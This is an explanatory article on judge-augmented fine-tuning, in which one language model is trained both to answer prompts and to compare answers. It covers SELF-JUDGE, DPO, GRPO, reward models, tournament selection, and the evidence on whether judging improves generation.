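# Judge-augmented fine-tuning: training one language model to generate responses and to judge them

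## What does it mean for one model to generate and to judge?

Judge-augmented fine-tuning trains a single language model both to answer prompts and to judge which of two answers to a prompt is better. Usually, a separate model scores the answers, and those scores guide the training of the model that wrote them. Using one set of weights for both jobs saves memory, but it is less obvious whether a model that gets better at judging answers will also write better ones.

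### Two tasks

Suppose someone asks how to keep a cast-iron pan from rusting. Answer A tells them to dry the pan over a low flame after washing it and to rub in a thin film of oil. Answer B explains that cast iron is an alloy of iron and carbon and that cooks have prized it for centuries. A language model can generate its own answer from the question alone. If the prompt also includes both answers and an instruction to pick the better one, the same model can judge them by outputting the letter A.

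The *generator* is the model in its role of answering prompts, and the *judge* is the model in its role of comparing or grading answers. (Papers also call the generator a "policy", and the judge a "critic", "referee" or "evaluator".) In both roles, the model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, it samples tokens one after another, perhaps several hundred of them. Judging can take a single token, because whoever runs the model can label two answers "A" and "B" and compare the probabilities it assigns to those labels. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in its SELF-JUDGE system, which treats the comparison of two answers as one more instruction for the model to follow.

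*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts judging formats by input (one candidate answer, two, or a longer list) and by output (a score, a ranking or a selection). The letter A above is a selection from a pair, while a mark out of ten for one answer is a score. The format matters because some of the training methods below need a number for every answer, and others need only the judge's choice of the best one.

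### Preference pairs and reward models

The data for nearly all of this consists of *preference pairs*, each a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). The labels come from people or from a strong model. In the pan example, the advice about drying and oiling is $y_w$.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to use such pairs, known as RLHF, in three steps. First, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict, token by token, the good answers in a dataset. When the dataset consists of preference pairs, SFT typically uses $y_w$ and ignores $y_l$, so it doesn't show the model what to avoid. The second step trains a separate *reward model* to give an answer a single number, which can be used to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the generator samples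 answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The reward model gets its numbers out of comparisons by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

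and training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs. With scores of 1.2 for the preferred answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the probability is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and the loss 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round, the probability is 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Only the gap enters the formula. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so a score has no meaning by itself.

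A reward model is usually a modified language model. Engineers often take a copy of the SFT model, add a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number, and train the result on preference pairs. So the standard pipeline already builds its scorer from the generator, but then trains the two separately. A model that judges in text doesn't need the added layer.

### What the second model costs

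The reinforcement learning step takes a lot of hardware. By Lambert's count, it needs at least three models: the generator, the reward model and the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the generator from before this step. Training penalises the generator for straying too far from the reference model, because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that popularised RLHF, adds a fourth, the *value model*, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Reinforcement learning researchers also call it the "critic", though it never compares two answers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it is typically the same size as the generator.

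Lee and colleagues list the parameters that each method must hold in memory as $p$ for SFT, $3p$ for RLHF and $2p$ for SELF-JUDGE, where $p$ is the size of the base model. The $3p$ cannot include a full-sized value model, so it may be too low for PPO. Their base model was Llama-2-7B, so each $p$ is seven billion parameters, or about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. Training needs considerably more memory for gradients. SELF-JUDGE needs only $2p$ because the frozen reference model, which must be in memory anyway, also serves as the judge.

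The reward model also adds a training stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. It may need retraining later, because as the generator changes, its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics, handles this by retraining the reward model on the generator's new samples, mixed with 10% of older data.

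### Learning from preferences without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the reward model altogether. They start from the usual goal: maximise the reward, minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the generator's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The best possible generator for this goal has a known form,

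$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

which is the reference model's probability for each answer, tilted towards high reward, with $Z(x)$ rescaling everything to sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward, giving $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put that into the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the DPO loss, which applies to the generator directly:

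$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the generator with its current weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the generator to the reference. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference pairs, and $\sigma$ is the same function as before. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely an answer is under the generator than under the reference.

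With $\beta = 0.1$, a log-ratio of +2 for the preferred answer (about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference) and −1 for the rejected one (about 0.37 times as likely), the quantity inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times [2 - (-1)] = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, the loss is about 0.55. If the generator starts as an exact copy of the reference, both log-ratios start at zero and the loss starts at 0.69, so this fairly large shift in the probabilities reduces the loss only modestly. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred answer gets *less* likely, provided the rejected answer's log-ratio falls faster. Lambert reports that this often happens.

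The DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". In one sense, every DPO-trained generator is already a judge, because anyone can compute $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for two answers and see which is higher. Asking the model which answer is better is different, because the DPO loss doesn't train it to answer that question.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the reinforcement learning and drops the value model instead. The generator samples $G$ answers to one prompt, each answer gets a reward $r_i$, and the *advantage* of an answer is its reward relative to the group:

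$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}.$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards and $s_r$ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes all the tokens of that answer more likely, and a negative advantage makes them less likely. If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are about +1.73 for the good answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The rewards can come from a reward model, an automatic check of the final answer, or a judge, but they have to differ between answers. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when every sampled answer solves the problem, or none does, all the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty can change the weights. The advantages are also zero when a judge gives every answer the same score, such as seven out of ten.

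### Where the answers come from

Training is *offline* when the answers come from a fixed dataset, *off-policy* when an earlier version of the model wrote them, and *on-policy* when the current version did. Usage varies, though. *DeepSeekMath* calls samples from the initial SFT model "offline", while Lee and colleagues would call them off-policy.

The distinction seems to matter in practice. In one *DeepSeekMath* experiment, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on its own correct answers to mathematics problems. One variant used only answers from the initial SFT model, while the other used fresh answers from the model as it trained. The two did about equally well early on, when the model had barely changed, but the variant with fresh answers later scored clearly higher on both benchmarks. Fresh answers don't appear to be a requirement, however. Lambert points to the open models Olmo 3 and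 SmolLM 3, whose preference data came entirely from other models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred answers, and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rejected ones. The theory is that the gap in quality between the answers matters more than which model wrote them.

Answers that a model has just generated have no labels because no person has compared them, so something else must compare them, thousands of times over. This is the practical case for a generator that can also judge. People mostly run DPO on fixed datasets, but it also works on-policy. The model samples two answers, a judge picks the better one, and the trainer applies the loss to that pair.

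### Three routes from judging to better answers

People who say that judging improves a model's answers may have any of three mechanisms in mind.

*Transfer* is a change in generation that comes from training on judgment alone, without using the model's verdicts for anything. The hope is that learning to tell a useful answer from a useless one also shapes what the model writes, since both tasks use the same weights.

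In *self-training*, the model judges its own answers, and the verdicts become preference pairs or rewards for training the generator.

*Self-selection* happens when someone uses the model. It samples several answers, picks one, and the user sees only that one. (Lee and colleagues call this "self-rejection".)

In an invented example, a model answers well 30% of the time and, when shown one good answer and one bad one, picks the good one 70% of the time. If it writes two answers and chooses between them, the user gets a good answer about 38% of the time. With a perfect judge, that would rise to 51%. In both cases, each answer the model generates still has a 30% chance of being good. Lambert stresses that "best-of-N" methods all leave the underlying model unchanged. A gain from self-selection is therefore not evidence of transfer.

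Self-training changes the weights, but a gain from it need not involve transfer from judging to generating either. The model's verdicts serve as labels, and a separate judge that gave the same verdicts would have supplied the same labels. To show transfer, an experiment has to train a model on judgment examples, leave its verdicts unused, and compare its single answers with those of a model trained without the judgment examples. If the training mix also contains good answers to imitate, as it does in judge-augmented fine-tuning, the comparison model has to be trained on those answers too. A model whose answers do not improve after judgment training may still be a good source of labels.

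Self-training and self-selection are more closely related. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy when it took a majority vote over its samples, but not the share of problems for which at least one sample was right. The paper tentatively concludes that training made correct answers more frequent without adding much new ability. The experiment used a separate reward model and covered only mathematics, but if the result holds more widely, self-training partly builds selection into the weights. Still, selection needs the judge to be right on the prompt at hand, while training can tolerate random mistakes because they tend to average out over many pairs. If the judge's mistakes consistently favor the same kind of response, however, the generator learns them.

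### What these studies mean by "alignment"

In most of this work, "alignment" means measured agreement with somebody's preferences, mainly about helpfulness. Lambert uses the phrase "empirical alignment" for maximising performance on particular skills, as opposed to checking a model against particular values. Lee and colleagues, for example, used only the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, because the two goals conflict. In their other dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rates answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty, so the preferences come from a model. They state that their experiments do not focus on safety. A better score in such a study means that people, or GPT-4, would pick the model's answers more often, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles a dangerous request.

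Three benchmarks appear often in this research. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to 805 questions over those of a baseline model. Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 as the baseline. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions from eight domains, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. Both benchmarks measure the generator, and their results are subject to any biases GPT-4 has as a judge. RewardBench, which Lambert describes as the first benchmark for reward models, measures how often a reward model or judge favours the answer labelled as better in a pair. Many papers also report *judge accuracy*, the same kind of measurement on preference pairs held out from their own training data.

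## How is a single model trained to do both?

Lee and colleagues presented SELF-JUDGE at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Using a set of preference pairs, they fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate good answers and to compare pairs of answers, all in one training run. They call this judge-augmented supervised fine-tuning (JSFT). The resulting model is ready for self-training and self-selection.

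*SLiC-HF* (2023), a method for training on preferences, fine-tuned a language model to read a document with two summaries and output "A" or "B". That model only ranked summaries, and a separate model wrote them. Lee and colleagues' judge also replies with a letter, but they put the ranking examples into the generator's own fine-tuning data, so one model learns both tasks.

### Two datasets from the same pairs

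The first dataset is the ordinary one for SFT. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, it keeps each prompt and its preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}} = \{(x, y_w) \mid (x, y_w, y_l) \in \mathcal{D}\}.$$

The second turns each pair into a question with a one-letter answer:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{Judge}} = \{(C(x, y_w, y_l),\, J) \mid (x, y_w, y_l) \in \mathcal{D}\}.$$

Here $C$ is the *judgment template*, a fixed text with slots for the prompt and the two answers. $J$ is the *judge token*, the letter of the slot that holds the preferred answer. JSFT trains on the union of the two datasets, $\mathcal{D}^{+}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{Judge}}$.

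Both kinds of example have an input $u$ and a target $v$ made of tokens $v_1, v_2, \dots$, so one loss serves for both:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JSFT}} = -\sum_{(u,v)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}^{+}_{\text{SFT}}} \;\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(v_t \mid u, v_{<t}),$$

where $v_{<t}$ stands for the target tokens before position $t$. Only target tokens count towards the loss. For a judgment question the target is the letter, so the model reads the rejected answer as part of the input but gets no training to write it.

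The cast-iron pan from earlier gives three training items:

| Item | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | The question about rust | The advice about drying and oiling |
| Judging, first order | The question, with the advice in slot A and the remarks about alloys in slot B | A |
| Judging, second order | The question, with the remarks about alloys in slot A and the advice in slot B | B |

If the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.6, that item contributes $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.51$ to the loss. At 0.9 it contributes 0.11.

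The second order keeps the model from learning to judge by position. If the preferred answer were always in slot A, the model could drive the judging loss to zero by always outputting "A". With both orders in the data, each letter is correct half the time for every pair, so the model can predict the correct letter only from the content of the answers.

For the helpfulness data, Lee and colleagues had 65,842 answers to imitate and 43,835 preference pairs. (The extra answers came from a later batch of the dataset, which they used only for imitation.) Each pair appears in both orders, which makes 87,670 judgment questions. These questions outnumber the answers but supply far fewer target tokens, because a verdict takes one token and an answer can run to hundreds. How much judging counts in training therefore depends on whether the software averages the loss over tokens or over examples.

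### The judgment template

In the published code for *SELF-JUDGE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a template has three parts: a system message with standing instructions, a user message with a question and slots to fill in, and the opening words of the assistant's reply. For UltraFeedback, the question is which response better suits an assistant who is helpful, honest, truthful and follows the user's instruction. The original instruction and the two responses follow, with the responses under the headings "Response A" and "Response B". The reply begins with a fixed sentence that stops just before the letter A or B.

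That stock sentence makes the next token the verdict, so the software can read the probabilities of the two letters at a known position. Without it, the model might start its verdict in any number of ways, and the software would have to search the text for a decision. Whoever runs the training also has to specify which two tokens to look at, since tokenizers often have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it.

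For the Anthropic data, the template includes the whole conversation so far, and only the last reply differs between the slots. The question is which assistant is more "helpful, harmless, and honest", although the labels in that part of the dataset are only about helpfulness. This mismatch probably matters little for a trained judge, because training rewards whatever rule predicts the letter. If the labels track helpfulness, the model will learn to judge by helpfulness however the question is worded. The mismatch could matter more for a judge that hasn't been trained for the task, since it has only the wording to go on.

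### Naming a principle and adding a rationale

One variant of the template names a single principle. UltraFeedback rates answers separately on each of its four principles, so the same two answers can appear in up to four questions, each with its principle defined in the system message. The correct letter can differ between these questions, since an answer that admits ignorance may be rated higher on honesty but lower on helpfulness. In the plain version, the label comes from the average of the four ratings.

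The variant has 202,887 judging comparisons, while the plain version has 57,266. That is about three and a half per pair instead of four, one for each principle, presumably because two answers with the same rating on a principle have no winner. When the model later judges new answers, it gives a verdict under each principle, and the answer that wins more of them wins overall. If the verdicts split two against two, the average probability across the principles breaks the tie. The model reads the two answers eight times per comparison, because it judges them in both orders under each principle.

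In the other variant, the target continues after the letter with a *rationale*, a written evaluation of each answer. GPT-4 wrote the rationales. According to *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 read four answers to an instruction at a time to keep its ratings consistent, and gave each answer a score and a rationale for each of the four principles.

The order of the target matters here. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a verdict $J$ followed by a rationale $R$ splits into two factors:

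$$\pi(J, R \mid C) = \pi(J \mid C)\;\pi(R \mid C, J).$$

The first factor doesn't contain $R$. The model writes the letter before the rationale, so the rationale cannot inform the verdict, and in use the software can stop generation after the letter. Lee and colleagues report that training with rationales makes the judge more accurate. Any such gain must come from training, where learning to predict rationales changes the same weights that produce the letter. The rationale is therefore also weak evidence of *why* the model chose A, since the model would have produced some defence of B if it had chosen B.

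Other judges reason before giving a verdict. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an off-the-shelf language model writes an assessment of two summaries. The software then appends the assessment to the prompt and reads the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". Here the verdict does depend on the written assessment, which can make it more or less accurate.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) trains a judge to work this way. For each pair of answers where the better one is known, the current judge writes several chains of reasoning, each ending in a verdict. The method discards the chains with the wrong verdict and picks one of the rest at random as a training target. If none is left, it drops the pair. Each round of training starts again from the original model, with targets from the latest judge. The filter would also keep a chain that reached the right verdict by bad reasoning.

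Reasoning before giving a verdict makes judging slower. A one-letter verdict takes a single pass over text that already exists, while two hundred tokens of reasoning take two hundred successive steps, about as many as writing a short answer. Lee and colleagues say this is why Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method Yuan and colleagues developed around the same time, builds its training sets in batches between rounds instead of judging each new sample as the model generates it.

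### Self-training, step by step

After JSFT there is one model that can answer and judge. Self-training begins by making two copies of it. One copy is the generator $\pi_\theta$, whose weights will change. The other copy stays frozen and serves as both the judge and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that DPO needs. Training then repeats the following loop:

1. Take a prompt $x$ and sample two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, from the current generator.
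2. Put both answers into the judgment template and read the frozen copy's probabilities for the letters A and B.
3. Swap the two answers, read the probabilities again, and average them for each answer.
4. Call the answer with the higher average $\hat{y}_w$ and the other $\hat{y}_l$. (The hats mark labels that come from the model.)
5. Update the generator with the DPO loss on this pair, and go on to the next prompt with the updated generator.

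This loop does not train on the human or GPT-4 labels. At this stage, the training code uses a dataset's preferred and rejected answers only for evaluation, so any collection of prompts would do. The frozen copy processes the answers four times per prompt, twice to judge them and twice to compute the probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat{y}_w \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat{y}_l \mid x)$ in the DPO loss.

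The third step is a remedy for *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favour whichever answer is in a particular slot. Training on both orders discourages this bias but doesn't guarantee that it disappears. The score of the first answer is

$$s(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\,P\big(\text{A} \mid C(x, y_1, y_2)\big) + P\big(\text{B} \mid C(x, y_2, y_1)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the judge gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.70 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. If the software used only one order, the winner would depend on which one: $y_1$ would win by 0.70 to 0.30 in the first, and $y_2$ by 0.60 to 0.40 in the second. The software averages the two probabilities for $y_1$ to get 0.55, so $y_1$ becomes the preferred answer.

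By the same numbers, the verdict depends more on the slot than on the answers. The answer in slot A gets 0.70 in one order and 0.60 in the other, an average of 0.65, which is 0.15 above an even split. $y_1$ averages only 0.05 above an even split. Averaging the two orders removes the slot's influence from the label, but it doesn't strengthen the remaining preference for $y_1$.

DPO then ignores the strength of that preference, so an average of 0.55 and an average of 0.99 lead to the same label and the same loss. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) criticizes SELF-JUDGE and several related methods for discarding this information.

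Lee and colleagues discard the judge token's probability because a language model's probabilities are not necessarily *calibrated*, meaning that verdicts with a probability of 0.9 may not be right 90% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues had earlier turned this probability into a reward for reinforcement learning by comparing each answer with a blank one. When Lee and colleagues tried this, the reward was almost always close to 1 because nearly any answer beats a blank one, so they had to compare each sample with the dataset's preferred answer instead. DPO avoids the problem because it needs only the order of two answers. The code also supports two similar losses with this advantage, a hinge loss and identity preference optimization (IPO).

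The judge is frozen so that it gives the same verdict on the same pair throughout training, which keeps the target fixed as the generator changes. The generator is also a copy of the model that can judge, so Lee and colleagues tried using that changing copy as the judge instead, and it did slightly worse.

### Choosing an answer by tournament

Self-selection needs only one set of weights in memory, because the trained generator judges its own $N$ samples. But a pairwise judge doesn't score individual answers, and judging every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, or 120 for 16 answers.

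SELF-JUDGE chooses an answer by knockout tournament, as SLiC-HF did with its separate judge. Each match eliminates one answer, so choosing one of 16 takes 15 matches, in rounds of eight, four, two and one. If the judge reads each pair in both orders, that takes 30 calls, compared with 240 for judging every possible pair that way. Matches within a round can run at the same time, so the user waits for four rounds of judging.

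A scalar reward model would need 16 calls for the same job, one for each answer. Computation grows in proportion to $N$ with both methods, so Lee and colleagues describe the two amounts as the same. However, each match requires processing two answers, while each reward model call processes one. When each match is run in both orders, the judge processes an answer 60 times in all, compared with 16 times for the reward model.

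The bigger weakness of a knockout is that one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. Suppose that one of the 16 answers is clearly the best and that the judge picks it with probability 0.8 in any match. If the errors are independent, it wins all four rounds with probability $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. That is much better than the 1 in 16 chance of picking it at random, but the best answer still loses more often than it wins. The loss matters less if the answer that knocked it out was nearly as good.

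The judge's preferences may also be circular: it may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The winner then depends on which answers are compared first. This can't happen with a reward model, because it gives each answer a single score and scores can always be ranked.

People also use tournaments to make training data. In *SLiC-HF*, ranking $m$ answers takes $m-1$ matches, and every match yields a preference pair. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a report on a Russian-language reasoning model, gets more pairs out of the same matches by assuming that if one answer beats a second, and the second beat a third, the first also ranks above the third. Its formula gives 32 pairs for a tournament of 16 answers. If preferences were circular, some of these inferred labels would be wrong.

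*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) notes that tournament ranking also creates a bias towards answers with higher reward. This bias is the purpose of self-selection. It doesn't arise in SELF-JUDGE's self-training, which samples only two answers per prompt and compares them once.

### Compared with a reward model or an outside judge

Two alternatives to a model that judges itself are the scalar reward model of standard RLHF and a separate language model that is already aligned. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (OAIF; Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the second. In a loop nearly the same as SELF-JUDGE's, it samples two answers from the current generator, gets a verdict averaged over both orders of the answers, and applies DPO or a similar loss. But OAIF doesn't train the judge for the task. In the main experiments, the generator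 was the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2 model and the judge was the large version, prompted with explicit criteria.

With $p$ for the size of the generator and $q$ for the size of an outside judge, the three designs compare as follows during training:

| | Scalar reward model with RLHF | SELF-JUDGE | OAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | $3p$, plus any value model | $2p$ | $2p + q$ |
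| Calls to compare two samples | 2, each reading one answer | 2, each reading both answers | 2, each reading both answers |
| Preference labels needed | Yes, to train the reward model | Yes, for JSFT | No, only prompts |
| Extra training for the judge | A separate stage | Part of SFT | None |
| To change the criteria | New labels and retraining | Usually new labels and retraining | A new prompt |

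The memory saving may be smaller than Lee and colleagues' theoretical counts suggest. The SELF-JUDGE experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a base model and trains small matrices added to it. Models that differ only in those matrices, including a reward model, can share one copy of the base weights. With careful engineering, a separate reward model therefore need not add close to a full $p$ of memory. It is more certain that SELF-JUDGE saves a training stage.

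OAIF's $q$ can be large, but it can also run on someone else's hardware, which requires a call for every verdict. Lee and colleagues overstate their objection that OAIF requires a superior aligned model, since Guo and colleagues also tried a judge of the same size as the generator and still improved on the starting model. Guo and colleagues also considered letting the generator judge itself, but worried that the judge would then have to have the generator's size and architecture, when a larger judge might do better.

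SELF-JUDGE's most demanding requirement is data. JSFT builds its questions from preference pairs labelled by people or by a strong model, and Lee and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation. OAIF needs no labels of its own, although an aligned model used as its judge will often have been trained on many. OAIF is also easier to redirect. Guo and colleagues got much shorter answers by instructing the judge to favour short responses, without new labels or retraining the judge. A JSFT judge has learned one template with one set of labels, so it may not follow a new criterion added to the question. The version with named principles can switch between the four it was trained on.

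*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* criticises scalar reward models for being hard to interpret and prone to picking up biases in their data. SELF-JUDGE doesn't obviously avoid either problem. Its judge outputs a single letter, which gives no more explanation than a score, and JSFT trains it on the same kind of preference pairs as a reward model, so it can pick up the same biases. Because the judge is frozen, it can also go out of date, as a reward model can, once the generator's answers have drifted away from the ones it learned to compare.

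## What do added judgment examples change?

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of mixing the two tasks right after JSFT, before any self-training. They compared the model's judging with that of a model trained only to judge, and its answers with those of a model trained only to answer. Learning to answer seems to have improved the judging, but the judgment examples did not improve the answers and may have made them slightly worse.

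### Answer training improves the judge

For their main ablation, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on different mixtures of the Anthropic helpfulness data. In the table, "base" answers are the preferred answers from the preference pairs, and "extra" answers are the 22,007 from the later, imitation-only batch. The last row is their ordinary supervised model. The AlpacaEval column gives the win rate against text-davinci-003.

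| Model | Trained to compare answers? | Answers to imitate | Judge accuracy | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Yes, with scores | None | 66.11% | – |
| Judge only | Yes, with letters | None | 66.49% | – |
| JSFT | Yes, with letters | Base | 68.32% | 5.78% |
| JSFT with extra answers | Yes, with letters | Base and extra | 67.84% | 20.26% |
| SFT | No | Base and extra | – | 24.75% |

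The judge-only model is 0.38 points more accurate than the reward model, so replacing the score with a letter makes hardly any difference by itself. Adding the base answers raises accuracy by another 1.83 points. Adding the extra answers then lowers it by about half a point. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because the extra answers came from a model already aligned with human preferences, so they differ from the answers in the base data.

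These differences are small. On a test set of 2,000 pairs, an accuracy near 67% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and Lee and colleagues report one figure per model, with no measure of variation across repeated runs. The half-point loss could easily be noise. The 1.83-point gain is more believable, but on its own it would be weak evidence.

The gain is larger with Llama-2-13B, where accuracy rises from 66.86% without JSFT to 72.13% with it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the benefit of answer training grows with model size. However, the 7B baseline they use in this comparison, 66.11%, is the reward model's figure in the table above, while the judge-only model scored 66.49%. The gain at 7B is 1.73 points over the reward model but only 1.35 over the judge. If the 13B baseline is also a reward model, the 5.27-point gain at that size combines the effects of answer training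 and of switching from scores to letters. The switch added only 0.38 points at 7B, so answer training probably still accounts for most of the gain. But two model sizes with one run each are not enough to establish a trend.

Lee and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns features of good answers by imitating them, and then uses those features to compare answers. Other researchers have trained scorers to generate text for similar reasons. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) compared two verifiers, which are models that estimate whether a solution is correct, after training one of them to predict the text of solutions as well. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) gave a reward model a second output layer for generating text and added a text-generation loss to improve the internal states from which the model computes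 its scores.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained one model to do both jobs on mathematics and string-manipulation problems. Their verifier reads a problem and one proposed solution, and its score is the probability it gives to the token "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the solution is correct. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{verify}}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{correct}}),$$

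where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{verify}}$ contains verification examples, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{correct}}$ contains correct solutions to imitate, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the solutions. Some solution data improved verification, but too much of it made verification worse. This matches the direction of Lee and colleagues' result on both counts, although the tasks here have checkable answers.

Lee and colleagues varied the judgment questions on UltraFeedback. The reward model reached 79.9% and the plain JSFT judge 80.5%. Asking about one principle at a time raised this to 81.6%, and adding rationales raised it to 84.0%. The test set is a tenth of the dataset's 64,000 prompts, so the rise to 84.0% is well outside sampling error. The 1.1-point gain from principles is harder to interpret because a judge trained with them can give four verdicts on the same pair. If Lee and colleagues combined those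 verdicts for this test, some of the gain may come from the extra verdicts rather than better training. They also removed rationales that compared an answer with others, so the version with rationales had slightly different data.

### What the labels teach the judge

A judge also learns accidental patterns in the labels. When two UltraFeedback answers had the same average rating, Lee and colleagues labelled the longer one as better, so the JSFT judge learns to favour length whether or not the longer answer is more useful.

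If the test pairs follow the same rule, the accuracy figures partly measure this habit. If a tenth of the test pairs were ties, a judge that always picked the longer answer would get all of those right and one that guessed would get half, a difference of five points in overall accuracy. That is more than the 4.1-point gap between the worst and best scorers on UltraFeedback. However, the rule can't easily explain why the judge with principles did better, because its training questions left out ties and a length rule in the test labels would, if anything, have put it at a disadvantage.

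In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in building RISE-Judge. They balanced their pairs so that the preferred answer was equally likely to be the shorter or the longer one. GPT-4o wrote the judgments, reasoning step by step before each verdict. For supervised training, Yu and colleagues kept a judgment only if GPT-4o picked the correct answer whichever answer came first, so that position would not decide the verdict either.

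A newer method, from *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026), adds pairs of responses that are meant to differ only in the quality being judged. It starts with judges that read a single response and decide whether it meets a criterion, such as being factually correct. Responses to different questions differ in many ways at once, so the labels don't make clear which difference matters. For each response, a language model writes a second response to the same question with the opposite label. Another model checks the pair in both orders, and each accepted pair becomes a question about which response meets the criterion. The judge trains on both kinds of question, but in use it reads only one response at a time.

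Researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B to judge responses on six criteria. The average macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the two possible verdicts, was 74.5 before training, 87.9 after training on single responses, and 90.4 after adding pairs of responses. Training on pairs alone gave only 75.9. A model can rank two responses correctly without being able to tell whether either is acceptable, so the pairs are useful mainly as a supplement. The gain from adding them ranged from 0.9 points for detecting unsafe content to 4.7 for detecting hallucinations.

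The experiment doesn't fully isolate the benefit of comparing responses. Adding the pairs nearly doubles the number of training examples and exposes the judge for each criterion to several hundred new responses. A natural control would add the same new responses as ordinary single-response questions, but Zangooei and colleagues don't include a model trained this way in their comparison. The pairs also aren't always as closely matched as the theory assumes. In one example, a user asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The first response gives tips and the second refuses, so they differ in tone and content as well as in safety. Zangooei and colleagues measured only judging, so their results don't directly show whether comparison questions would improve a model's answers.

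### The answers get no better

The last two rows of the first table compare generation with and without judgment examples. The supervised model won 24.75% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, and the JSFT model won 20.26%. Both started from Llama-2-7B, imitated the same 65,842 answers and trained for one epoch with the same batch size and learning rate, but the JSFT model also trained on 87,670 judgment questions. This is close to the test for transfer described earlier, because the model's verdicts had not yet been used for anything. Transfer would have raised the JSFT model's win rate above the supervised model's, but it was lower.

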